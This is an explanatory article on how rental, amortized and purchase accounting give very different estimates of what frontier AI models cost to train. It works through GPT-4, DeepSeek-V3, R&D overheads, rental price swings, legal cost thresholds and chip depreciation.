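# How accounting method changes estimates of what frontier AI models cost to train

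## What a training cost estimate counts

Training is the stage of building an AI model in which thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data, often for weeks or months. For the largest systems, called frontier models, the computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Developers rarely publish this cost, so outsiders estimate it, and their estimates depend heavily on the accounting method. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, three methods give about $78 million, $40 million and $800 million.

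The rental estimate, $78 million, is what the run's computing would cost at a cloud provider's hourly prices. The amortized estimate, $40 million, is the value the hardware lost during the run plus the cost of electricity. The purchase estimate, $800 million, is the full up-front price of the chips, servers and networking equipment. All three cover only the final training run, the one that produced the released model.

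Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, worked together on all three figures, so the spread does not come from a dispute between institutions. The rental figure appeared in the 2024 edition of Stanford's annual AI Index. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) then added the amortized and purchase figures using much the same data.

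### Chip-hours

Rental and amortized estimates both start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours the run lasted. This is easy to calculate when a developer publishes both numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives the example of 128 of Google's TPU chips running for two days, which is 6,144 chip-hours.

For many models, nobody outside the company knows how many chips ran or for how long. Researchers can then work backwards from the training run's total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performed. For a standard language model, they can estimate this total from the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards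 takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

The other ingredients are the chip's peak speed, which manufacturers publish, and utilization, the share of that peak that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. The formula is then:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

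Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens of text requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹² = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The run therefore takes 2.5 million chip-hours, and at $2 per chip-hour the rental estimate is $5 million. The estimate would be $6.7 million at 30% utilization and $4 million at 50%.

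Those 2.5 million chip-hours could be 10,000 chips running for a little over ten days, or 2,500 chips running for about six weeks. The rental estimate is the same in both cases, and the amortized estimate is nearly the same. The purchase estimate is four times as high for the larger cluster because it depends on how many chips the developer needed rather than how long they ran, and that number can't be calculated from total FLOP alone.

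The inputs to the GPT-4 estimates are weak. When developers disclose nothing, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues take chip numbers and run lengths from "credible third-party reporting" (*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, 2024). Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by reliability and gives GPT-4 the lowest grade, "Speculative", because its hardware and training time are known only from secondhand reports. That grade nominally means a 90% interval stretching a factor of 31 in either direction, but it is a coarse label, and Cottier and colleagues treat chip-hours as generally accurate to within a factor of three. Even the smaller error matters, because it would change both the $78 million and the $40 million estimates by the same factor. Since both estimates use the same chip-hours, any agreement between them is not evidence that the chip-hours are right.

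The cost of newer models is often harder to estimate because leading developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train its Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some took considerably less. Cost estimates based on an inflated FLOP figure would have overstated the rental and amortized costs by the same factor.

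A fallback method in Epoch AI's documentation can produce such an error. When a model's hardware and design are both unknown, Epoch AI's researchers estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose scores and compute are both known. This method will overestimate the compute used by a developer that trains more efficiently than its peers, as McCandlish believes Anthropic does. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency, which requires some idea of how efficient the secretive developer is.

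### The final run and the work around it

A training cost estimate depends on how much activity it counts as well as the price it assigns to a chip-hour. A figure quoted without its scope can mislead as badly as one quoted without its price basis. Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates data, and abandons some attempts. Afterwards, it fine-tunes and evaluates the model. It also pays researchers throughout.

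Cottier and colleagues attempted this wider count for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. For the computing, they multiplied the final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence behind that range is thin:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took computing equal to about 14% of the main run, which sets a floor of 1.14 before counting any failures or other experiments.
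- The OPT-175B developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- In the project behind BLOOM, an openly published language model, smaller models took about 63% of the computing, which implies a factor of 2.7.
- One estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole had one unit of experimentation for every two of training, with some retraining already included in the latter.

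The upper bound of 4 is a judgement about how many large experiments might plausibly come before a run. Cottier and colleagues calculated the median from the bounds rather than measuring it. They assumed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), whose median is the geometric mean of its symmetric bounds, √(1.2 × 4) ≈ 2.2.

On this basis, the amortized hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost about $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. The $90 million is very close to 2.2 times the $40 million for the final run. It seems to be the final-run estimate scaled up by a factor taken mostly from other projects, since nobody outside OpenAI observed what its experiments cost.

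Across the four models, research staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost when their equity is included, and 19–33% when it is not. With equity included, hardware made up 47–64% and energy 2–6%. To estimate staff cost, Cottier and colleagues took the contributors listed for each model, assumed what fraction of their working time each one gave (a median of 20% for every model except Gemini Ultra), and multiplied by the length of the project and by typical pay. Median pay, including equity, taxes and benefits, was $330,000 a year.

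These assumptions are rough, and Gemini Ultra shows how much they can matter. Staff account for 49% of its estimated cost, the highest share of the four models, and its paper lists 941 contributors where GPT-4's lists 284. Cottier and colleagues tried to correct for the longer list by counting most of the minor contributors at only about 1% of a full-time job, but they suspect that the result is still too high. Google also gets its own chips at low cost, which reduces the hardware cost and so raises the staff share. It is also unclear how to value equity in a company as young as OpenAI was when it built GPT-3.

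The staff share of the total also depends on whether computing is priced at rental or amortized cost. Rental estimates are about twice as high as amortized ones on average. If salaries are 40% of a total that uses amortized computing costs, doubling the price of computing lowers their share to 25%. Even this widest count leaves out training data purchases, the data centre buildings, and the people who operate them.

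MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed how much they had spent on computing for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that money went to the final training runs of released models, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

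| Company | Spending period | R&D computing | Share going to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours with the formula above. They assumed 15–35% utilization for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax rents all of its research computing, and OpenAI owned little hardware in 2024, as Epoch AI notes in its account of that year's spending. Rental prices therefore apply to both the part and the total in each percentage, so the percentages are low almost entirely because of the difference in scope.

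The MiniMax figure is the least certain of the three. One model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and its cost could plausibly be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the final-run share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share of 12.3% is probably too high, because its disclosed total covers fees to outside computing providers but not hardware it owns.

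These shares imply that total research computing cost about 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, which is above the whole range that Cottier and colleagues used. The figures are not quite comparable, because a company's annual research budget includes work for future models and models it never releases, while Cottier and colleagues were estimating the cost of developing one model at a time. Experiments also use chips less fully than final runs do, so the gap is wider in dollars than in FLOP. Still, if a released model's cost should include some share of the company's abandoned work, a factor of 2.2 looks too low for recent models.

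A company's total computing bill covers even more, because it includes the cost of answering users' requests. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. By comparison, renting the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would cost about $140 million under the worked example's assumptions.

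### Altman's remark about GPT-4

The best-known figure for GPT-4 from inside OpenAI comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who put the training cost at "more than" $100 million. Fortune (2024) described the remark as vague, and it is hard to disagree. Altman stated neither what activity the figure covered nor how OpenAI had priced the computing. Several combinations of scope and price land near it or above it:

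| Scope | Price basis | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | Amortized | $40 million |
| Final run | Rental | $78 million |
| Computing for the whole development | Amortized, hardware only | $90 million |
| Whole development, with research staff | Amortized | roughly $140–190 million |
| Computing for the whole development | Rental | roughly $170 million |
| Final run | Purchase | $800 million |

The two figures are rough extrapolations. Multiplying the $78 million by 2.2 gives about $170 million. If hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost, as it did across the four models, then the $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million, including staff and energy.

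The $40 million amortized estimate counts depreciation from a single run, while Altman's figure may include salaries and many months of experiments, so the gap between them doesn't show that the estimate is less than half of what it should be. OpenAI still owned little computing of its own in 2024, so the more natural guess is that Altman had some kind of rental basis in mind. Even then, his figure could cover either the final run or the whole development, because the rental estimates for the two fall on either side of $100 million, and $100 million is well within the lower estimate's margin of error.

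Anthropic made a similar remark about a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that the model "cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a note by Mollick that Simon Willison (2025) quoted. The 10²⁶ FLOP limit is too loose to show which prices the cost figure is based on. Under the worked example's assumptions, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at rental prices and about 4 × 10²⁵ at half the price per chip-hour, which is closer to an amortized cost. Both are well below 10²⁶.

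## The case for cloud rental prices

A rental estimate needs only two numbers:

rental estimate = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Most of the judgement is in choosing the rental price, because the same chip can rent for $1.40 or $12 an hour on the same day, depending on the provider and how long the customer commits to renting it.

### Choosing a price

Cottier and colleagues collected 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023 and matched them to models by chip type, likely provider and date. They looked for Google Cloud prices for Google's models and Microsoft Azure prices for OpenAI's, because Microsoft is OpenAI's partner. For the date, they counted back from the model's publication by the length of the training run plus two months for preparation, then used the price closest to that date.

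The date rule is crude. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even for a three-month training run the rule gives October 2022, but GPT-4 had finished training by the end of August. Cottier and colleagues call the rule's two-month allowance an educated guess, and they found that the exact date made little difference because their price data were sparse and prices changed little over time.

Cloud providers publish an on-demand price for customers who can leave at any time, and lower committed prices for customers who reserve chips for one or three years. When Cottier and colleagues asked providers for a few custom quotes, they found that prices were negotiable and could be well below the published ones. They therefore used the three-year committed price by default, because they judged it closest on average to what a developer would pay, even on a shorter contract. Neither their rental estimates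 nor those in Stanford's AI Index use on-demand list prices. Cottier and colleagues had thus already tried to address the objection that no large developer pays the list price, although a few quotes are weak evidence for the size of the usual discount.

When the rental price they needed was missing, the researchers substituted the nearest equivalent. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), they first looked for a price for the same chip and provider at another date, then for the same chip from another provider. If a provider had published no three-year price, they estimated one from its other prices and its average discount.

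### The AI Index series

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published training cost estimates based on cloud rental prices, made by Epoch AI's researchers, in two editions of the AI Index. For the 2024 edition, the researchers started with 138 large models and found enough information to estimate costs for 48. They revised those estimates and added newer models in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

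| Model | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | $930 | $670 |
| GPT-3 | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| PaLM | $12.4 million | $12 million |
| Llama 2-70B | $3.9 million | $3 million |
| GPT-4 | $78 million | $79 million |
| Gemini Ultra | $191 million | $192 million |
| Mistral Large | – | $41 million |
| Grok-2 | – | $107 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | – | $170 million |

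Both editions adjust for inflation, which may explain why the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each rose by about $1 million. But restating an old cost in more recent dollars raises it, so inflation can't explain why the estimate for the original Transformer model fell by 28%. The researchers must have changed the price, the chip-hours or both.

The 2025 edition refers readers to a paper by Cottier and colleagues for its method. Cottier and colleagues describe the rental method there but recommend the amortized method for frontier models when enough data are available. Readers who check the edition's $79 million figure for GPT-4 against the paper will find $40 million as the main figure.

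The estimates appeared in the research chapter of both editions. The table of contents for the same chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists no section on training costs, though the chapter notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training duration for several of their largest models. Epoch AI's database still contains cost estimates for newer models, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts them up to July 2026. But those estimates are amortized, so using them to extend the AI Index series would combine two methods whose results differ by about a factor of two and make growth look slower than it was.

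### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known rental estimate comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The company trained the model on its cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final fine-tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

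Some commentators doubted these numbers, but the chip-hours are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of 37 billion and 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which over 2.664 million chip-hours comes to roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is about 35% of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, an ordinary figure for a large run. (DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic at lower precision, where the peak is higher, so its true utilization was lower.)

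*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately calculates 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's count. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it is based on an assumed price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

The price matters even more in comparisons with American models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The AI Index's $170 million estimate therefore works out to about $5.50 per chip-hour, nearly three times the price DeepSeek assumed. This makes Llama look 30 times as expensive as DeepSeek-V3, although it used only 11 times as many chip-hours. At $5.50 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $15 million.

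Other developers' figures also work out at about $2 per GPU-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own model, lists $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, which took about 1.376 million H100 hours. It also lists $0.53 million for one stage of MiniMax-M1's training, which took about 258,000 H800 hours. These models are easy to compare with DeepSeek-V3 but not with the models in the AI Index.

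In early 2025 critics argued that salaries, capital spending and research made DeepSeek's true development cost much higher than $5.6 million. Stanford HAI summarises their case in a footnote, which links to a CNBC story from 31 January 2025 about an estimate that DeepSeek's hardware spending could be as high as $500 million.

The $500 million estimate and DeepSeek's figure could both be right, because they measure different things. Divided among the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek-V3's training cluster, $500 million would be about $244,000 per chip, several times what such a chip costs even with its share of the servers and networking. The estimate must therefore cover far more hardware than DeepSeek-V3 used, and it counts the full purchase price of equipment that the company could use again. DeepSeek's researchers had also stated that their figure left out earlier research and experiments.

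The critics were right to object when people took $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, that computing would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding salaries. DeepSeek's actual share is unknown, so this range only gives a sense of scale.

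### What a market price includes

The rental method is simple because it doesn't require a depreciation rate, an electricity price or a guess at how much of a cluster's cost goes on networking. It also works for Google's TPUs, which customers can rent but can't buy.

Cloud rental prices cover the cost of data centre buildings, staff and loan interest, which Cottier and colleagues leave out of their amortized estimates, because a cloud provider has to recover these costs from its customers to stay in business. The prices also include the provider's profit margin, which a developer with its own data centre doesn't pay. They can therefore overstate what one company spends, but they account more fully for the resources that training needs.

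The main economic argument for using cloud rental prices is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the chips. A company that trains a model on its own chips gives up the chance to rent them out or use them to serve paying users. Under this argument, identical runs by an owner and a renter use up equal value, so they should have the same cost. Accounting that depends on who owns the chips would make the owner's run look cheaper, even though it displaced just as much other work.

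The rent an owner gives up by using its own chips depends on demand. If customers would have rented only 70% of the chip-hours, the owner gave up 70% of the full rent. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, it gave up almost nothing. The estimate should also use a price that customers actually pay, which is another reason to prefer a negotiated or committed price to the on-demand list price.

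Cottier and colleagues expect rental prices to overestimate the cost of frontier models, because the developers usually own their chips or have private rental agreements. This applies to the largest estimates in the AI Index. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs, so the $191 million estimate is Google's chip use multiplied by a price that Google sets for outside customers. Meta also trained Llama 3.1-405B on its own hardware. OpenAI rented from Microsoft, a major investor that had reasons to offer it a price no ordinary customer could get.

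I think this objection matters most for estimates of how much money a developer spent. A three-year committed price reflects an ordinary bulk discount, but not a private deal or the cost of owning chips. The objection is much weaker for estimates of what an outsider would have to pay to repeat the run, or what the chips could have earned in other uses.

### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to Akash Network, a computing marketplace citing figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Through 2025, the market had expected rents for H100-generation chips to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand, including for Anthropic's Claude models and for open models, and to AI companies spending newly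 raised capital on chips.

Rental prices rose faster for newer chips. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology markets, reported that the price of Nvidia's B200 on one index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks prices that providers post publicly. Its median on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 and the older A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Changes in the mix of chips and providers may explain part of these increases, since each median uses whatever listings exist that month.

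Even for a single chip, the rental price depends on how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). List prices vary far more, from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 on demand at the largest ones, with Google Cloud at about $11.06, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

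Applied to DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, and treating an H800 as equivalent to an H100, these prices give very different costs for the same run:

| Price basis | Per chip-hour | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $4.7 million |
| DeepSeek's assumption | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $6.6 million |
| Transaction index, October 2026 | $2.74 | $7.6 million |
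| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $9.8 million |
| Implied by the AI Index for Llama 3.1-405B | $5.50 | $15.3 million |
| Google Cloud on demand, 2026 | $11.06 | $30.8 million |

Cottier and colleagues did not need exact dates because the prices in their data were stable. For a model trained on B200s in spring 2026, moving the date by six weeks could double an estimate based on short-term prices. A three-year committed price should vary less, since it reflects expectations over a longer period. Rising rents also affect owners and renters differently. A company that bought its H100s in 2023 paid nothing more for them in 2026, but it gave up more rental income by using them for training.

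### The $100 million threshold in law

Legislators have used rental prices to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill required developers to calculate that cost from average cloud market prices at the start of training. A company therefore couldn't have avoided regulation by citing the low cost of its own chips, and regulators wouldn't have needed to inspect its private contracts.

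The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used the same two thresholds and also priced computing at cloud rates. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the $100 million test for covering large developers with one based on annual revenue.

The cost test would have added little for a run on H100s. Under the earlier worked example's assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.44 per chip-hour. Even the low contract price of October 2025 was higher than that.

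Faster chips could have changed the result. A B200 is roughly twice as fast as an H100, so the same run would have taken about 35 million chip-hours. At the index price of early March 2026, it would have cost about $80 million, below the threshold, but six weeks later it would have cost about $172 million.

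## The case for counting the hardware itself

A developer that buys its own cluster pays no rent. It uses the cluster for one job after another and bears the loss in value as the equipment ages. The purchase and amortized estimates both start from the cost of the cluster.

### What a cluster costs to buy

Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a single chip and add the equipment it needs:

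purchase cost per chip = chip price × server factor × networking factor

The server factor covers processors, memory, the links between chips in the same server, and the manufacturer's markup. To estimate it, the researchers compared the price of Nvidia's DGX, a ready-made server with eight chips, with the price of eight separate chips. The server cost 1.54 times as much for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100, the chip used for GPT-4. For other chips they used the average, about 1.64.

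The networking factor covers the equipment that connects the servers. In Nvidia's reference design for a large H100 cluster, this equipment makes up about 19% of the total cost. The servers make up the other 81%, so the total is the server cost divided by 0.81, or multiplied by about 1.23.

An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying that price by a server factor of 1.66 and then by 1.23 gives about $30,600 per chip. At that price, 25,000 chips would cost $766 million, close to the round figure of $800 million that Cottier and colleagues give for GPT-4. The server factor may be too high for a cluster of this size, because large developers tend to buy a more customizable type of server. Cottier and colleagues found very little information on the price of those servers. One cost breakdown of an H100 server implies a factor of only 1.4 instead of the usual 1.64, which would make a cluster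 about 15% cheaper.

### What one run uses up

To amortize this cost, Cottier and colleagues assume that old chips lose value as new ones improve. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 10^0.14 ≈ 1.38. A year-old chip can compete with a new one only if its price falls to 1/1.38, or 72%, of what it was. The formulas are:

value at start = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

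hardware cost of run = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours and 0.14 ln 10 is about 0.32, so the formula deducts about 32% of a chip's starting value over a full year. This is more than the 28% a chip loses in a year, because the formula applies the starting value to the whole run even though the chip's value falls a little each day. The difference is small for a three-month run, and this simplification means the formula needs only chip-hours, not the length of the run.

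GPT-4 was trained on A100s, which came out on 14 May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow another 90 days for delivery. The training run ended in August 2022 after about 95 days, so the chips were roughly 1.75 years old when it began.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of value left | 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | 57% |
| Value at start | $800 million × 57% | $455 million |
| Share of that value lost in the run | 95/365 × 0.32 | 8.4% |
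| Hardware cost | $455 million × 8.4% | $38 million |

Electricity has its own formula:

energy cost = chip-hours × maximum power per chip × average load × facility overhead × electricity price

The run used 25,000 chips for 95 days, or about 57 million chip-hours. An A100 server draws up to about 0.8 kilowatts per chip. Cottier and colleagues assume that Nvidia hardware averages 75% of its maximum power, and that cooling and power distribution add 10% at a company like Microsoft. At about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $3 million. That brings the total to $41 million, close to the published $40 million.

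The inputs also match Epoch AI's other data, but the matching figures are not independent confirmations. Epoch AI lists a training time of 95 days and, in its table of cluster sizes, 25,000 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives 90 to 100 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces both the number of chips and the 90 to 100 days to leaked data that SemiAnalysis analysed.

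### Why the two figures differ by a factor of 20

Dividing the purchase cost by the hardware cost of the run cancels out the number of chips and their price:

purchase cost ÷ hardware cost of run = 10^(0.14 × age) ÷ (0.32 × run length in years)

The ratio therefore depends only on how old the hardware is and how long the run lasts:

| Run length | New hardware | One year old | Two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
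| 30 days | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| 90 days | 13 | 17 | 24 |
| 180 days | 6 | 9 | 12 |

GPT-4's ratio is about 21, or 20 with electricity included. The ratio depends on how new the chips are, so it doesn't work as a general conversion rate. On brand-new A100s, the same run would have had a hardware cost of $67 million and the same purchase estimate.

Longer runs bring the two figures closer together. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A nine-month run on new chips would use up more than a fifth of the cluster's value.

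The age adjustment is questionable because it starts when the A100 became available, not when Microsoft bought the chips that OpenAI used. It implies that the cluster had lost $345 million in value before GPT-4's training began. But in Cottier and colleagues' price data, the A100 sold for $12,500 in 2022, only 17% less than in 2020, while the formula implies a fall of nearly half over two years. If Microsoft bought the cluster new at the 2022 price, and server and networking prices fell in proportion, the cluster cost about $640 million and the training run used up about $54 million of that. The amortized total would then be $57 million instead of $40 million.

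### Pricing chips that Google doesn't sell

Google's TPUs have no purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues estimated one in two ways. For a low estimate, they took the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100 system, $8,665 per chip, and adjusted it for the TPU's relative performance and release date. After they removed the cost of the server, the estimate was about $2,200 for a TPU v4, the version Google used for Gemini Ultra. This estimate leaves out Google's research and development and the cost of designing the chip with Broadcom.

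For a high estimate, they worked out what a GPU (the type of chip Nvidia sells) with the same performance would have cost at the time. That gives about $12,100, which includes Nvidia's profit margin. They then took the geometric mean of the two:

√($2,203 × $12,119) ≈ $5,170

With this method, the researchers' estimates for all four TPU versions range from about $5,050 to $5,460. The server and networking factors roughly double the cost, although the researchers are unsure whether factors from Nvidia systems apply to Google's.

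A geometric mean is a reasonable compromise when two estimates differ by a factor of five, but nothing in the data shows that the true cost is near the middle. Using either estimate alone would change the hardware cost by a factor of about 2.3. The better choice also depends on whose cost is being estimated. The manufacturing cost plus an allowance for development is closer to what Google spends, while the GPU price is closer to what another company would have to pay for the same computing power.

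### How fast chips lose value

Changing the depreciation rate has a surprisingly small effect on the amortized estimate, even though the rate looks like its most debatable number. The rate of 0.14 has a 90% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.18. Cottier and colleagues found that the low end reduced their estimates by 15% on average and the high end raised them by 10%. They also tried an extreme rate of 0.3 because of a claim that a single GPU's performance at running models had improved a thousandfold in ten years. That rate raised the estimates by 30%.

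A higher depreciation rate has little effect on the estimated hardware cost because the chips lose a larger share of their value during the training run but are worth less when it starts. For GPT-4's chips, which were 1.75 years old, the cost peaks at about $44 million, at a rate of roughly 0.25, and falls at higher rates. The estimate is stable partly because the formula assigns any faster loss of value to the period before the run.

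Company accounts usually follow a different rule, straight-line depreciation, which spreads the purchase price evenly over an assumed useful life. For a chip that costs $30,000 with its share of the server and network, the hourly charges compare as follows:

| Age of chip | Formula | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $1.10 | $1.14 | $0.57 |
| Two years | $0.58 | $1.14 | $0.57 |
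| Four years | $0.30 | none | $0.57 |

For new chips, the formula is close to a three-year write-off. For GPT-4's older chips, it gives $38 million, equivalent to straight-line depreciation over about 5.5 years. Straight-line depreciation would give $69 million over three years and $35 million over six, a much wider range than the sensitivity tests suggest. The choice of useful life therefore matters under ordinary accounting rules, and investors have been arguing about it since 2025.

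Large technology companies steadily lengthened the assumed lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI, in its annual report. Meta instead extended the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. This reduced Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

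The investor Michael Burry argues that chips stay economically useful for only two or three years. He estimates that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that Brightman also thinks chips' real lives are much shorter than the five or six years in company accounts. On this view, a chip's useful life ends when its revenue no longer covers its costs, even if the chip still works. Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen them stay in use that long.

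The evidence on physical wear supports assuming longer hardware lives. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google Cloud retired its last P100s nine years after launch and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, and that neither did so because the chips had stopped working. At one American supercomputing centre, operators physically replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These low rates support Cottier and colleagues' decision to leave hardware failures out of their depreciation rate.

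Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that whether old chips still earn enough is a separate question. Rental data for 2026 are encouraging for owners. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% in March to 90% in September, while the short-term rental price rose 20%. Ornn also puts the hourly price of a five-year A100 contract at 80% of the one-month price, though the A100 would be more than eleven years old when the contract ended. Ornn sells this kind of data, and the contract prices are its analysts' estimates, not actual offers. Six months of strong demand also can't establish how long a chip will be useful. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years.

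Rents don't fit the formula used by Cottier and colleagues very well either. The formula would have reduced the A100's value by about 15% over the same six months. If resale values followed rents, a training run on A100s that summer might have used up no value at all. The amortized estimate is based on a long-term trend in technology, so it misses swings in the market for existing chips.

In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) isn't persuaded that the useful lives the companies assume are unreasonable. He is more concerned that US accounting rules don't require companies to depreciate an asset's components separately, and that revising an asset's useful life changes only future charges. Zeoli objects that chips earn most of their money early, while straight-line charges stay level. The formula's falling charge handles this better, even if one disputes the 0.14 rate.

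### Which costs matter to whom

For a developer that keeps its chips busy, amortized cost is the more sensible measure of what a model cost to train. After the run, the same cluster can train another model or serve users, so charging its full price to each job would count the same equipment repeatedly. By December 2025, Microsoft's largest data centre could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to Lee. The price of the whole site is therefore a poor guide to the cost of one such run.

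An amortized estimate also breaks the cost down by component, which a rental price can't do. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, chips averaged 44% of the cost, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

The purchase estimate is more useful for questions about who can compete and who bears the risk. A company can't buy 8% of a cluster for three months, so someone has to put up the $800 million before training starts. If the model fails or demand for computing collapses, that investor is left with the chips. Renting moves the risk to the cloud provider, but a provider that builds a cluster for one customer will usually want a long commitment.

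Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in May 2026 at $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI calculates that the annual cost of such a site, including the return investors require, would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

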